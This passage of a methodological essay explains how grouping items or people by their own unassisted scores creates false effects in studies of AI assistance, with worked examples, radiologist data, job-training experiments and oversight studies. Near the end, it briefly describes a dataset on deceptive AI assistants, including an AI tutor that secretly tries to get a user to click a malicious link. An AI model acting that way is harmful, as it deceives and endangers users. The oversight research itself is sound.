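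Dunning finally argues that the pattern is real whatever its cause, and he is partly right. People who do badly on one set of questions do overestimate themselves more on a separate set, and a teacher could use that fact without knowing the reason. But the extra overestimation that comes from reusing a score is not real in this sense, because it would disappear if the same people took another test.

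The false gain in the worked example is entirely of the second kind. If the researchers sorted the items with one set of unassisted answers and measured unassisted success with another, experts would be right on 32.7% of the hard band in both arms, and the gain would disappear.

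## Which ways of grouping are circular, and which are safe?

The false gain in the worked example arises because an unlucky answer can both push an item into the hard band and lower the unassisted success rate in that band. More generally, a grouping is circular if the chance error in an answer can affect both the group an item or annotator lands in and the effect measured in that group. A grouping without this problem is safe as long as the assistance can't change which items or people are in the group.

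The table applies these checks to common designs. "Too high" means that the measured effect of assistance is higher than the true one.

| Basis of the groups | Hard items or weak annotators | Easy items or strong annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed attributes, such as subject or job title | No bias | No bias |
| Answers from a separate expert panel | No bias | No bias |
| Test before random assignment, comparing arms | No bias | No bias |
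| Same test, comparing people before and after | Too high | Too low |
| Unassisted arm's own answers | Too high | Too low |
| Annotators' unassisted scores on study items | Too high | Too low |
| Model fitted to the unassisted arm | Too high | Too low |
| Assisted arm's own answers | Too low | Too high |
| Each arm's early scores, with a fixed cut-off | Too low if the AI helps | Too low if the AI helps |
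| Answers from both arms together | Too low if the effect varies between items | Too high if the effect varies between items |

### Sorting items with a separate panel

If a separate panel of four experts sorts the items in the worked example, the false gain disappears, because the panel's luck doesn't affect the success rates that the researchers measure afterwards. Grouping items by the AI's confidence also avoids this error, if the researchers record the confidence before anyone answers.

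*ARCH-B* (2026), a benchmark for AI models, used models instead of experts to group questions by difficulty. It grouped them by how many of four screening models had answered them correctly, then measured the accuracy of the remaining models. Their accuracy was 28.65% on the 33 questions that no screening model had solved, 41.38% on the 77 that one had solved, and 59.02% on the 244 that two had solved. The remaining models also did better on the questions that more screening models had solved, so the groups reflected real differences in difficulty.

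The new rates are also well above the screening models' own rates of 0%, 25% and 50%. The remaining models may have been stronger, but regression to the mean would produce a similar pattern even if they weren't. In the worked example, the corresponding rates for new experts are 25%, 37.5% and 50%. Anyone who used the screening models' scores as a baseline would have put the remaining models almost 29 points ahead on the hardest questions.

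Using a separate panel to group the items removes the bias, but noisy bands still make real differences between bands look smaller. Suppose the AI in the worked example corrects 40% of the wrong answers on every item and leaves the right ones unchanged. If the researchers knew each item's true success probability, they would find a gain of 29.5 points on the hardest 37% of items and 10.5 points on the easiest 37%. With bands from a four-person panel, they would find gains of 26.9 and 13.1 points. The gap shrinks from 19 points to 14 because each band contains some items that belong in another band.

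If items were sorted into difficulty bands using the unassisted arm's own answers, the same AI would show a gain of 44.2 points on hard items and a loss of 4.2 points on easy ones, a gap of about 48 points. The AI would seem to do harm on easy items even though it never makes an answer worse.

### Testing skill before random assignment

Annotators' scores on a skill test also depend partly on luck, but researchers can safely use them to group annotators if everyone takes the test before being randomly assigned to work with or without the AI. Lucky and unlucky scores are then equally common in both arms, on average. *Using Auxiliary Data to Boost Precision in the Analysis of A/B Tests* (2023), about experiments on an online learning platform, similarly defines subgroup effects for groups that exist before randomization, such as students with high or low prior academic performance.

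The annotators from the earlier reliability example take a 20-item test, and the lower half averages 49.2%, although its true accuracy is 56.2%. The researchers then give half of all the annotators an AI that raises each user's accuracy by 5 points. On new items, the lower-half annotators average 56.2% without the AI and 61.2% with it. Regression to the mean raises the average in both arms by 7 points, so the difference between them is still the AI's true effect of 5 points.

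Comparing people with their own test scores would reproduce the earlier false result, in which the lower half appeared to gain 12 points and the upper half to lose 2. Dell'Acqua and colleagues split consultants by their scores on a first task. That split is therefore safe for comparing people with and without GPT-4, but not for measuring how much each half improved on its first score.

In a small study, one arm may by chance get more of the people who were unlucky on the test. This adds noise to the result but doesn't bias it, and recruiting more annotators reduces the noise. Dropout is more serious, because if weak annotators quit more often when they have no AI, the people left in the two arms are no longer comparable.

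A noisy test blurs differences between people, just as a small panel blurs differences between items. If the benefit of AI falls steadily as skill rises, a median split on this 20-item test would show only about 59% of the gap in benefit that a perfect split would.

### Sorting by unassisted answers from the study

Bands built from the unassisted arm's own answers fail the test, as the worked example shows. Medical researchers face the same problem when they combine many trials to see whether a treatment works better where patients are at higher risk. They plot the risk in each trial's treated group against the risk in its control group, which stands in for the patients' underlying risk. Tran and Guolo (2025) explain in *Modeling the Role of Baseline Risk and Additional Study-Level Covariates in Meta-Analysis* that the control group's rate is a noisy measure of that risk, and the noise tends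 to flatten the fitted line unless researchers correct for it.

In the worked example, the AI changes nothing, so a line relating assisted to unassisted success should have a slope of 1. With four answers per item, the fitted slope is only 0.5, which is another form of the false result from the difficulty bands.

The problem is usually much worse for items than for trials, because each item has so few answers. On the log-odds scale that Tran and Guolo use, the squared standard error is 1 divided by the number of events plus 1 divided by the number of non-events. The standard error is therefore 0.18 for a trial in which 40 of 200 control patients fall ill, but 1 for an item that two of four experts get right.

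Sorting annotators by their unassisted scores on the study items is circular for the same reason. The error grows when researchers use the same answers to group items by difficulty and annotators by skill. Each unlucky answer then makes the item look harder and the annotator look less skilled, and it also lowers the unassisted success rate for the combination of difficulty and skill groups they are placed in.

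Suppose in the worked example each expert answers 20 items alone and 20 different items with the AI. The experts all have the same skill, but the researchers split them at the median of their unassisted scores. The table gives the false effect for each combination, in percentage points.

| Experts' unassisted scores | Hard band | Medium band | Easy band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower half | +21.4 | +8.8 | −12.1 |
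| Upper half | +12.1 | −8.8 | −21.4 |

Although the AI has no effect in this example and the experts are equally skilled, the researchers would conclude that the AI helps most when weak experts face hard questions and hurts most when strong experts face easy ones. Using a separate panel to group the questions and an earlier test to group the experts would remove both errors.

### Sorting by results with assistance

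Grouping items into difficulty bands by the assisted arm's answers reverses the error. Items that score low in that arm by chance look hard, so in the worked example the AI would appear to lower success on hard items by 17.3 points and raise it on easy items by the same amount.

Using separate answers to form the groups and measure the effect doesn't help if the AI has influenced the grouping. *A Survey on Causal Inference* (2020) describes the general problem. When a treatment changes an intermediate result, treated and untreated people with the same value of that result are different kinds of people, so comparing them doesn't give the treatment's effect.

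For example, suppose an AI raises every annotator's accuracy by 10 points, from an average of 60% to 70%. Researchers call people weak if they score below 50% on their first 20 items, then measure the AI's effect in each group on the next 20. About 23% of the unassisted annotators count as weak, but only 6% of the assisted ones do. Those 6% were unusually weak or unlucky, while the 23% include many who would have scored 50% or more with the AI's help. The measured effect is about 6.5 points for the weak group and 8.8 for the strong group. Both figures are below 10 because the AI moved people from the top of the weak group to the bottom of the strong one.

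Difficulty can also be judged by pooling the answers from both arms, as the study of diagnosis checklists did when it averaged the accuracy of medical students with and without aids. If the AI has no effect, pooling is harmless, because luck in either arm counts equally towards an item's difficulty band and shifts both success rates in the same direction. If the AI helps with some items more than others, pooling makes those items look easier.

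As an extreme case, suppose experts alone have a 50% chance of answering each item correctly. With AI, their chance rises to 100% on half of the items and stays at 50% on the rest. Each item gets four answers without AI and four with it, and the researchers call it hard if at most two of the eight are correct and easy if at least six are. An item that the AI helps with always has at least four correct answers, so it is never called hard. The measured effect is zero in the hard band and about +30 points in the easy band, although all the items were equally difficult for experts alone.

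### Predicting groups with a model

Researchers sometimes want to know whether a treatment works best for people who would have done badly without it. Nobody can observe how a treated person would have done untreated, so researchers predict it. David McKenzie describes the usual procedure in the World Bank's *Endogenous stratification*, with job training and smaller school classes as examples. Researchers fit a model that predicts the control group's results from characteristics such as age and education. They use it to predict untreated results for everyone in both groups, and then compare treated and control people with similar predicted results.

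Abadie and colleagues, whose work McKenzie summarizes, showed that this makes the treatment look too good for people with low predictions and too bad for people with high ones, even though the characteristics are fixed before the study. The model fits some of the luck in the control group's results. An unlucky person in that group slightly lowers their own prediction and the predictions for people with similar characteristics, and also lowers the average that researchers compare with the treated group. The treated people's luck doesn't affect the model.

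In an ordinary linear regression with k coefficients fitted to n people, a person's own result has an average weight of k/n in that person's prediction. With 20 coefficients and 100 unassisted annotators, the average weight is 20%. With as many coefficients as people, the model reproduces everyone's score exactly, so the researchers are again sorting the unassisted arm by its own answers.

With 1,000 people the weight falls to 2%, but according to the World Bank post, the bias can still be substantial in samples of about that size. The bias depends on how well the characteristics predict the result. If they truly explain only 2% of the variation, about half of the spread in the predictions comes from chance.

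### Choosing questions by how people did on them

Researchers can also create the error when they decide which questions to keep. If they keep only questions that nobody on a panel solved, every panel member scores 0% on the final set, whatever their skill. GPQA Diamond, a widely used set of 198 graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry, was selected in the opposite way.

For GPQA, specialists wrote questions and two other experts in the same field tried to answer each one. According to a post on an NYU site by one of the benchmark's creators, a question qualified for the Diamond subset if both experts answered it correctly, or if one did and the other made a clear mistake. By the definition in the original GPQA paper, most non-experts also had to get it wrong.

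The rule has a sensible purpose, since agreement between experts is evidence that a question has one correct answer. But it makes the validators' scores on Diamond useless as a measure of what experts can do. They were right 65% of the time on all the questions collected, and Diamond by definition excludes every question that both of them got wrong, so their scores on it are too high. The non-experts' scores are too low because the rule also selects questions by their answers, so Diamond exaggerates the gap between the two groups.

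In the worked example, if the researchers kept only the items that two experts had both answered correctly, those experts would score 100% on the set and new experts would score 67%.

OpenAI avoided the problem by recruiting its own experts with PhDs to answer the Diamond questions (*Learning to reason with LLMs*, 2024). They scored just under 70%, compared with 78% for OpenAI's o1 model, according to a Nature article quoted in Human Progress' *In awe scientists impressed by latest ChatGPT model o1*. OpenAI later gave 70% as the expert baseline for GPQA when it reported a score of 92% for GPT-5.2. The new experts' scores aren't inflated by the lucky answers that helped some questions get into the set. But the set still contains only questions that other experts could answer, so experts would probably do worse on the full collection.

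*SciPredict* (2026), a benchmark on predicting the results of scientific experiments, also used a separate group of experts for its human baseline and matched their fields to the questions. A new group can also check the answer key, which is useful because the selection rule doesn't guarantee that every Diamond question is sound. Validators sometimes reach the expected answer for the wrong reason, and according to the NYU post, some questions in the set probably contain mistakes.

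*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) selected puzzles partly because people had failed them. In the first study, 27 students tried to work out the missing panels of visual patterns, and their average accuracy was 37.0% before they saw any AI output. For a second study, the researchers drew ten puzzles from a pool that included those most of the students had failed and other hard ones. They randomly assigned 100 participants to five arms. People without AI were right 24.6% of the time, and those in the four arms with AI were right 53.5–60.5% of the time.

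If the researchers had used the first group's answers as the unassisted baseline for the puzzles it had failed, the baseline would have been too low. They avoided this by collecting new answers in every arm. Bad luck in the first study may have put a few ordinary puzzles in the pool, but this would affect all five arms equally. Both studies recruited students through university mailing lists, so some people may have taken part in both, but random assignment would tend to spread them across the arms. The gain of 29 to 36 points is therefore free of circular grouping.

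Testing new participants doesn't make the puzzles typical, however. Cohen and colleagues also chose the puzzles so that the AI's prediction was right on six out of ten. Someone who accepted every prediction would score 60%, about 35 points more than people managed alone. On puzzles that people solve 60% of the time alone, accepting every prediction from an AI with the same accuracy would gain them nothing. The AI's accuracy also resulted from the selection, since one of the two systems behind the predictions had scored 87.9% on a standard set of these puzzles. The study gives a fair estimate of the effect on its ten puzzles but is a poor guide to the effect on others.

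### How much data would be enough?

With unlimited unassisted answers to every item, circular grouping would create no false gain, because observed success rates would equal the true probabilities. But getting close to that takes far more data than most studies have. In the worked example, getting the false gain in the hard band below one point takes about 130 experts per item. For the annotators split at the median, each person would have to answer about 220 items alone.

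A separate panel requires far fewer answers. For a study with 200 items, 130 experts per item would mean 26,000 unassisted answers, and some bias would remain. A separate panel of four would need 800 extra answers and would remove the bias completely, although it would sort items into bands less precisely.

How much bias is tolerable depends on the size of the effect. A false gain of one point hardly matters if the AI raises success by 20 points, but it is half the size of a true two-point effect. Adding items doesn't reduce the bias in difficulty bands, but adding people to the unassisted arm does reduce it in groups predicted by a model, as long as the number of coefficients stays the same.

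Collecting more data cannot correct groups that the AI has influenced. In the example with pooled answers, if the researchers had unlimited answers, every item the AI helps with would have a success rate of 75% and every other item would have a success rate of 50%. The researchers could then sort the items perfectly by whether the AI helps, but they would be mislabeling this as difficulty.

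## How large has the bias been in real studies?

Researchers can estimate the false gain in a real study by analysing the same data with and without circular grouping. They have done this in studies of radiologists using AI, a job-training programme and small school classes.

### Radiologists reading chest X-rays

Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, used data on 140 radiologists and 324 patients to look for traits that predict which radiologists benefit from AI. Radiologists gave the probability, from 0 to 100, that an X-ray showed each of 15 findings, such as fluid around the lungs or a broken rib. In the assisted arm, they also saw an AI model's probabilities. The reference answer was the average probability from five experienced chest specialists.

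A radiologist's error is the distance from that reference, so an answer of 30 has an error of 20 points if the specialists averaged 10. The benefit of AI is the unassisted error minus the assisted error. Of the 140 radiologists, 107 read 30 cases without AI and 30 different cases with it. The other 33 read the same 60 cases both with and without AI, in sessions two weeks apart.

The AI made little difference on average. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023), who ran the experiment, found in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* that its predictions did not improve performance overall. This makes the data a good real counterpart to the worked example.

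In their main analysis, Yu and colleagues measured each radiologist's skill, as unassisted error, on one set of cases and the benefit from AI on another. The slope of the line relating benefit to error was positive but not statistically significant. To show why separate cases matter, they also ran a circular analysis that used all the cases for both measures. The slope was then 0.357, so a radiologist with one more point of error seemed to gain 0.357 points more from the AI. Without a correction for noise in the measure of skill, it was 0.309. Both circular slopes were highly significant (P < 0.001), but Yu and colleagues call the relationship "hallucinated".

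The circular slope of 0.357 was large in practical terms. Radiologists' unassisted errors ranged from about 6 to 14 points, so the slope implies that the weakest reader would gain 2.9 points more than the strongest. That is slightly more than the full range of estimated benefits across all 140 radiologists, which was 2.7 points (−1.3 to +1.4). Unassisted error thus seemed to explain almost all the variation in benefit between radiologists.

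The circular analysis also made the AI look harmful to the best readers. In the band with the lowest unassisted errors, the AI appeared to raise errors by 1.1 points (confidence interval 0.8 to 1.5). With separate cases, the increase was 0.3 points, and the interval included zero. A hospital relying on the circular analysis might have withheld the AI from its best radiologists without good reason.

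Yu and colleagues found the same pattern with a different measure, AUROC, which is the chance that a reader gives a higher probability to a random patient with a condition than to a random patient without it. They also tested the 15 findings one at a time. With separate cases, three still showed a significant link between unassisted error and benefit, but none did after a correction for running 15 tests.

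### Do weaker radiologists gain nothing extra?

Part of the 0.357 may reflect a real relationship, even though the result was not significant. If benefit were unrelated to skill, reusing the cases would produce an uncorrected slope of 1 − reliability, by the same reasoning as for the false gain. The ratio of the two slopes (0.309/0.357) implies a reliability of about 0.87, so reuse alone would give a slope of only about 0.13. The rest of the 0.309 could be chance, noise that the correction missed, or a modest tendency for weaker radiologists to gain more.

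A later reanalysis, Martin's (2026) *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, gives some support to the last possibility. It used all 227 radiologists available from the experiment and scored each answer as right or wrong. To avoid circularity, Martin explained the benefit on each case using a skill score based only on the radiologist's other cases. Radiologists were right 90.1% of the time alone and 90.6% with AI. Those whose unassisted accuracy was one standard deviation higher gained 0.34 percentage points less from AI, a difference just short of the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.052).

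The relationship became clearer when Martin also accounted for calibration, meaning how closely a radiologist's average confidence matched their accuracy. Among equally well-calibrated radiologists, those whose accuracy was one standard deviation higher benefited 0.69 points less on average (p = 0.005). Better-calibrated radiologists benefited more than others who were equally accurate. This may be because people who know when they are likely to be wrong are better at deciding when to take advice.

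Martin's data come from the same experiment, so the result is not an independent replication. Martin also did not preregister the analysis. In a subsample of 140 radiologists, meant to resemble the one Yu and colleagues used, the link with accuracy was not significant even with calibration included. The two papers are compatible if weaker radiologists gain slightly more from AI and the circular analysis greatly exaggerated the difference.

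### What else predicted the benefit

Yu and colleagues also tried fixed attributes, which avoid circularity. Among the 136 radiologists with survey answers, neither years of experience, specialization in chest imaging nor previous use of AI tools predicted the overall benefit. When they combined all three in a model, the group with the higher predicted benefit gained 0.07 points and the group with the lower predicted benefit gained 0.09.

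To see how well a perfect predictor could have done, they also split the radiologists at the median of the benefit itself, after pulling each person's estimated benefit towards the average to reduce the influence of luck. The upper half gained 0.47 points and the lower half lost 0.36. The size of this gap is some evidence that radiologists really differ, but its very small P value adds none, because any set of numbers split at its own median will show a gap between the halves.

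Other studies differ on whether experience affects how much people benefit from AI. *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, a study of 223 dermatologists, found no significant difference in benefit between early-career and established doctors. But according to the review *AI-Assisted Fracture Detection in Orthopedic and Trauma Imaging*, less experienced readers generally gain most. That review included trainees and emergency doctors, while the radiologist experiment included only radiologists, so experience may matter mainly before people specialize.

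The AI's accuracy predicted its effect on radiologists' errors much better than their experience did. When the AI's probability was within 20 points of the reference, its help reduced their errors by 0.7 points on average. When the probability was more than 80 points off, its help increased their errors by 16.8 points, though such large mistakes were rare. The trend ran the other way for pneumonia and one related finding.

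Yu and colleagues again used separate cases and found that radiologists' error without the AI strongly predicted their error with it, both overall and for 12 of the 15 findings. Average error with the AI was 8.0 points in the most accurate band of radiologists and 14.9 points in the least accurate. The circular analysis might have led readers to expect that the AI would bring everyone to the same level, but it did not.

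### A recent study without separate data

Many studies don't have enough data to measure skill separately. In *Floor Raiser or Ceiling Limiter?* (2026), 38 children made up stories with and without an AI system. The correlation between the quality of a child's unassisted story and the child's improvement with AI was −0.73, which suggests that weaker storytellers gained more.

However, the researchers warn that the unassisted score is part of the improvement score. Two sets of scores that are pure noise would therefore give a correlation of about −0.71, so −0.73 is weak evidence by itself. An AI that brought every child's story to a similar standard could also produce a strong negative correlation. The researchers' checks suggested that task order and rating noise could not fully explain the result, but they acknowledge that only a separate test beforehand could rule out regression to the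 mean.

### Job training

Circular grouping can also arise when researchers use a model to predict how people would do without help. Abadie, Chingos and West (2013), in *Endogenous Stratification in Randomized Experiments*, measured the resulting bias in two well-known American experiments. The final version appeared in the *Review of Economics and Statistics* in 2018.

One experiment tested a federal job-training programme in the late 1980s. It randomly offered training and help finding work to 1,681 of 2,530 men, and the other 849 received no offer. Over the next 30 months, the men with the offer earned an average of $1,516 more than the men without it. Policymakers would want to know whether the programme helped the men who would otherwise have earned least.

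The circular method fits a model to the 849 men without the offer, uses it to predict everyone's earnings from traits such as age, education and previous earnings, and divides all the men into three groups by predicted earnings. Abadie and colleagues compared it with three alternatives. The leave-one-out method predicts each man's earnings from a model fitted without him. Repeated sample splitting fits the model to a random half of the men without the offer, uses the other half to measure the effect, and repeats this 100 times. The simplest alternative uses no model and groups men by what they earned in the year before the experiment.

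| Method of grouping | Low group | Middle group | High group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circular | +$2,380* | −$719 | +$2,397 |
| Leave-one-out | +$574 | +$35 | +$3,647* |
| Repeated sample splitting | +$789 | +$254 | +$3,569* |
| Earnings before the experiment | +$1,279 | −$68 | +$3,972* |

Asterisks mark effects significant at the 5% level. With the circular method, the only significant gain is in the low group, equal to 12.6% of average earnings without the offer, whereas with all three alternatives it is in the high group. The circular method would therefore have supported the programme as a way to help the men most in need, although the better methods provide little evidence that it helped them.

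However, the better methods don't prove that the high group gained more than the low group. With leave-one-out, the gap is about $3,100, but the estimates are so imprecise that a gap this large could plausibly arise by chance.

On real data, the methods' estimates also differ by chance, so comparing them doesn't isolate the bias. Abadie and colleagues therefore simulated 10,000 experiments with realistic men and a programme that had no effect. On average, the circular method estimated a gain of $1,018 in the low group and a loss of $1,082 in the high group. Each error is about two thirds of the real programme's estimated average effect. In the low group, the method produced a significant result 15% of the time, three times as often as it should have.

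The model had about 21 coefficients for 849 men, so a man's own earnings had an average weight of only 2.5% in his prediction. The bias is still this large because earnings vary greatly for reasons that age and education don't capture, and even a small share of that variation is a lot of money.

The bias can be much larger in smaller experiments. In another simulation, Abadie and colleagues used 200 people, half of them untreated, and an outcome with a standard deviation of 10. The false gain in the low group was 2 to 3 points with 10 predictors and 4 to 7 points with 40, depending on how much each predictor contributed. With 5,000 people, it was always below 1 point. Many human-AI studies are closer in size to 200 people than to 5,000, so a researcher who predicts unassisted scores from a long questionnaire could easily create a false gain of half a standard deviation.

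### Class size

The other experiment randomly assigned children in Tennessee to small or regular classes. Abadie and colleagues used the mathematics scores of 3,764 kindergarten pupils. Small classes raised scores by 0.17 standard deviations on average.

The circular method showed gains of 0.37 for pupils with low predicted scores and 0.27 for the middle group, and a loss of 0.13 for pupils with high predicted scores. All three results were significant, so small classes seemed to harm the strongest pupils. With leave-one-out and repeated splitting, the loss shrank to about 0.05 and was no longer significant.

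The gain for the weakest pupils remained at 0.32 to 0.33. Small classes therefore probably did help weaker pupils more, but the circular method exaggerated the difference. In a simulation based on this experiment but with no effect from small classes, the bias was about 0.05 standard deviations in each direction. That is small compared with the gain for the weakest pupils, but about as large as the remaining effect on the strongest.

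### The student grant and similar studies

A 2011 working paper by Goldrick-Rab and others attracted much more public attention. Abadie and colleagues describe how it tested a grant for Wisconsin university students from poorer families. The grant had no overall effect on whether students stayed enrolled. The researchers then used the circular method to divide students into thirds by their predicted chance of staying. Three years after the students started university, the grant appeared to have raised enrolment by 17 percentage points in the bottom third and lowered it by 15 points in the top third.

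These figures closely resemble the worked example, with no effect overall, a large gain at the bottom and a nearly equal loss at the top. The researchers called the finding exploratory, but several education newspapers covered it. A grant could conceivably harm students who were likely to stay anyway, but circular grouping would produce the same pattern even if it didn't. Abadie and colleagues did not reanalyse these data, so their paper doesn't show how much of the 17 and 15 points was bias.

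Abadie and colleagues list four more studies whose results fit the pattern. In one, small classes in early childhood raised later college enrolment by 11 percentage points among the fifth of students least likely to enrol, and had no effect on anyone else. In another, a mentoring programme reduced risky behaviour among high-risk teenagers and increased it among low-risk ones. The grant researchers left their grouped estimates out of a later working paper, and the published versions of two of the other studies also omit theirs, but Abadie and colleagues don't say why.

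### Misleading advice in trip planning

Researchers can also go wrong by ignoring people's unassisted performance. In *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance*, Liu (2026) reanalysed five public datasets to see how well people cope when an AI gives bad advice. In one dataset, 258 people worked on trip-planning tasks at three levels of complexity. They gave an initial answer, saw the AI's advice and then gave a final answer.

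Liu looked only at the tasks where the AI was wrong. The share of correct final answers ranged from 21% to 72% across the study's six conditions and varied strongly with task complexity. The chi-squared statistic, which measures how far the differences between groups exceed what chance would produce, was 14.02. With three levels of complexity, a value above about 6 is significant at the 5% level. A reader might conclude that complex tasks make people more vulnerable to bad advice.

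But most of the apparent vulnerability was ordinary difficulty. People's answers already differed in the same way before they saw any advice, and when Liu adjusted for these initial answers, the statistic fell to 4.26 (p = 0.119). The bad advice lowered average accuracy by only 1.6 points, from 47.3% for the initial answers to 45.7% for the final ones.

Complexity may still affect vulnerability. Wrong advice can lower accuracy only by changing right answers, and people started with few right answers on the hardest tasks. Their accuracy on those tasks could therefore drop only slightly even if they had a strong tendency to follow the AI.

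Liu corrects the mistake of ignoring the unassisted answers, which would lead a reader to mistake a difference in starting points for an effect of the advice. This differs from circular grouping, in which researchers use the unassisted answers twice. The experimenters set the complexity of each task in advance, so a lucky answer could not move a task to another level. Unlike the false gain in a difficulty band, this problem would remain even with unlimited answers, because the starting points would still differ.

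### How common is the error?

In all these cases, conclusions about who benefits or suffers depended on how researchers used a measure of performance without help. The radiologists' average benefit and the average effects of job training and small classes were the same however the researchers formed the groups, so the bias could not be detected from the averages.

These cases can't show how often published results are wrong, because they are not a random sample. Abadie and colleagues picked two large, famous experiments and listed other studies whose results looked suspicious. Studies that used the same method and found nothing striking would not have made the list. Among the human-AI studies here, only the radiologist experiment directly compares circular and separate measurement.

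The size of the bias doesn't carry over from one study to another because it depends on how noisy the unassisted scores are. A study with 4 answers per item will usually have much noisier scores than one in which each radiologist judged 15 findings on dozens of X-rays. To find out how common the error is, someone would have to draw a random sample of human-AI studies, check how each one formed its groups, and reanalyse those that share their individual answers.

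## What changes when questions are grouped by the AI's performance?

Many human-AI studies group questions by how the AI did instead of how people did, using either the correctness of the AI's answer or the AI's confidence. They do this because someone who reviews an AI's answers can raise the final score only by replacing a wrong answer with a right one, so a reviewer's accuracy on the AI's mistakes matters more than their overall accuracy.

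### How much can people add?

Shi and colleagues define two quantities for this purpose. The opportunity is the share of all items on which people are right and the AI is wrong. The risk is the reverse, the share on which the AI is right and people are wrong. If someone could always pick the right answer whenever either source had it, the result would be

best possible accuracy = AI's accuracy + opportunity

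The improvement over the better of the two sources equals the opportunity or the risk, whichever is smaller.

In their study, unassisted committees were right on 62.5% of the items and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 65.3%. The opportunity was 12.7% and the risk 15.5%, so always choosing the better answer would have given 78.0% accuracy. If people and the AI had made their mistakes independently, the opportunity would have been 62.5% × 34.7%, or 21.7%. The actual opportunity was much smaller because they tended to fail on the same items.

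The opportunity cannot exceed the AI's error rate. Shi and colleagues rejected one dataset because a model already scored 96% on it, which left people at most 4% of the answers to correct. They accepted only datasets on which a screening model scored below 70%. Their 12.7% therefore comes from tasks chosen to leave room for correction, and the figure for oversight work in general could be lower.

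Nobody knows in advance which answers are wrong, so researchers look for a rule that chooses between the person and the AI. A rule beats the AI alone only if it chooses the person's answer on more items from the opportunity than from the risk. Shi and colleagues tested rules based on confidence in 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and human-AI pairing. On average, the rules scored 0.3 points below the better of the person or the AI alone. The researchers had picked the best rule for each combination by its score on the test items, which should make the rules look better than they are.

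### Questions on which the AI has low confidence

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) used 1,886 items from nine sources, on subjects from graduate-level science to deceptive AI assistants. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini answered each item 20 times, and its most common response counted as the AI's answer. The researchers left out one set of factual questions, on which the AI scored 98.3%. On the test items from the other eight sources, the AI was right 68.9% of the time, and majority votes of unassisted people were right 49.9% of the time. The opportunity was only 8.9%.

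The researchers therefore tested assistance on items where the AI's stated confidence was in the lowest 10% for the dataset, or the lowest 20% for one dataset. This gave 191 items, of which they kept 122 for testing. People answered correctly 28.4% of the time alone and 38.3% of the time when they saw the AI's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation.

That is slightly above the AI's 37.7%, but the lead is only one item. By majority vote, the assisted people got 47 of the 122 items right and the AI got 46. The AI's figure may also be a little too low, because the same 20 responses supplied both its answers and the confidence used to select items for the subset. With 20 responses per item this error should be small, but it could still be enough to account for a one-item lead.

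Xu and colleagues then split the 122 items by whether the AI's most common answer was right.

| AI's most common answer | Items | People alone | With two suggestions | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 46 | 43.5% | 60.9% | +17.4 points |
| Wrong | 76 | 19.3% | 24.6% | +5.3 points |

The first effect is statistically significant and the second is not (p = 0.213). About two thirds of the overall gain came from the 46 items the AI got right, although they make up 38% of the subset. But one significant result and one non-significant result don't establish that the effect differs between the two groups. By a rough calculation from the published confidence intervals, the 12-point gap has a confidence interval from about −2 to +26.

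Xu and colleagues interpret the pattern as overreliance, meaning that people accept the AI's suggestions too readily. But the gain would probably be smaller on the second group even if people judged the suggestions sensibly, because there were fewer good suggestions to accept. Their data on individual choices are more direct evidence of overreliance. Where the AI's most common answer was wrong, people adopted one of its suggestions 61.0% of the time, and those answers were right in 22.0% of cases. People who rejected the suggestions were right in 28.9% of cases. However, people chose whether to reject a suggestion, so those who did may have known more or faced easier items.

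Low confidence is also a poor guide to some of the AI's mistakes. By the researchers' measures, GPT-5-mini was no more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones on 306 items about deceptive AI assistants. Grouping those items by confidence would therefore separate right answers from wrong ones almost at random.

With a second kind of assistance, an earlier version of the divided task that Shi and colleagues used, all the final answers to the 17 deception items in the test subset were wrong. In one conversation, an AI tutor secretly tried to get a user to click a malicious link. GPT-5-mini turned the conversation into ten questions about gardening, the tutor's apparent subject, and none about whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously.

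### Questions that the AI gets wrong

Shi and colleagues applied the same split to a much larger set of 35,613 judgements by 416 annotators on their 3,957 items. They compared the candidate answers, which came from Sonnet, with Sonnet's own results. They compared the divided task, which used Google's Gemini 3 Flash, with Gemini's own results.

| Assistance | Committee accuracy where the AI was wrong | Change where the AI was right | Overall accuracy |
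|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate answers (Sonnet) | 36.7% → 20.6% | +7.3 points | 62.5% → 61.7% |
| Divided task (Gemini) | 36.2% → 21.8% | +11.5 points | 62.5% → 64.5% |

Overall accuracy barely changed because the gains and losses nearly cancelled out. For Sonnet, a loss of 16.1 points on 34.7% of the items and a gain of 7.3 points on the other 65.3% average out to a loss of 0.8 points. But the opportunity fell from 12.7% of all items to about 7%, so the assisted annotators had become much less useful for catching Sonnet's mistakes. The radiologists' errors also rose when the AI's probability was far from the reference.

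The candidate answers were meant to prevent this by showing alternatives in random order, without the AI's confidence. But Shi and colleagues found that they seldom helped people find the right answer when the AI's preferred answer was wrong and another candidate was right. In these cases, among people who chose a listed candidate, only 11% picked the right one on the dataset about deception by AI models, and 16% on a dataset about which of two replies a user preferred. Both datasets have two possible answers, so choosing at random would have been right about half the time. The AI's written reasons may have made its wrong answers more persuasive.

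Shi and colleagues did not establish that they had assigned annotators to the arms at random. They collected the answers for the arms in separate studies in July and August 2026, so the annotators may have differed in skill or effort. This risk is greatest where few people took part. On the safety of AI agents' plans, only 11 annotators answered without assistance, giving about 175 answers each, while 21 and 43 worked in the two assisted arms.

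A difference in skill alone can't easily explain the whole pattern, though. Less skilled annotators would normally do worse on both kinds of item, but the assisted annotators did worse where the AI was wrong and better where it was right, as they would if they followed its advice. The direction of the effect is therefore more credible than its exact size.

### Two faults in the data

Shi and colleagues also describe two mistakes they fixed before reporting these results. Both changed the number of votes per item in one arm, and each was large enough to mislead them about the effect of assistance.

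The first involved answers collected before they built their rating platform. These answers had no label for the type of assistance, so the software counted them as unassisted. On one factual dataset, the unassisted arm then had 7.26 answers per item, compared with about 3.15 in the assisted arms. Larger committees usually vote more accurately, so people seemed to do better without the AI. Removing the old answers reversed the apparent effect.

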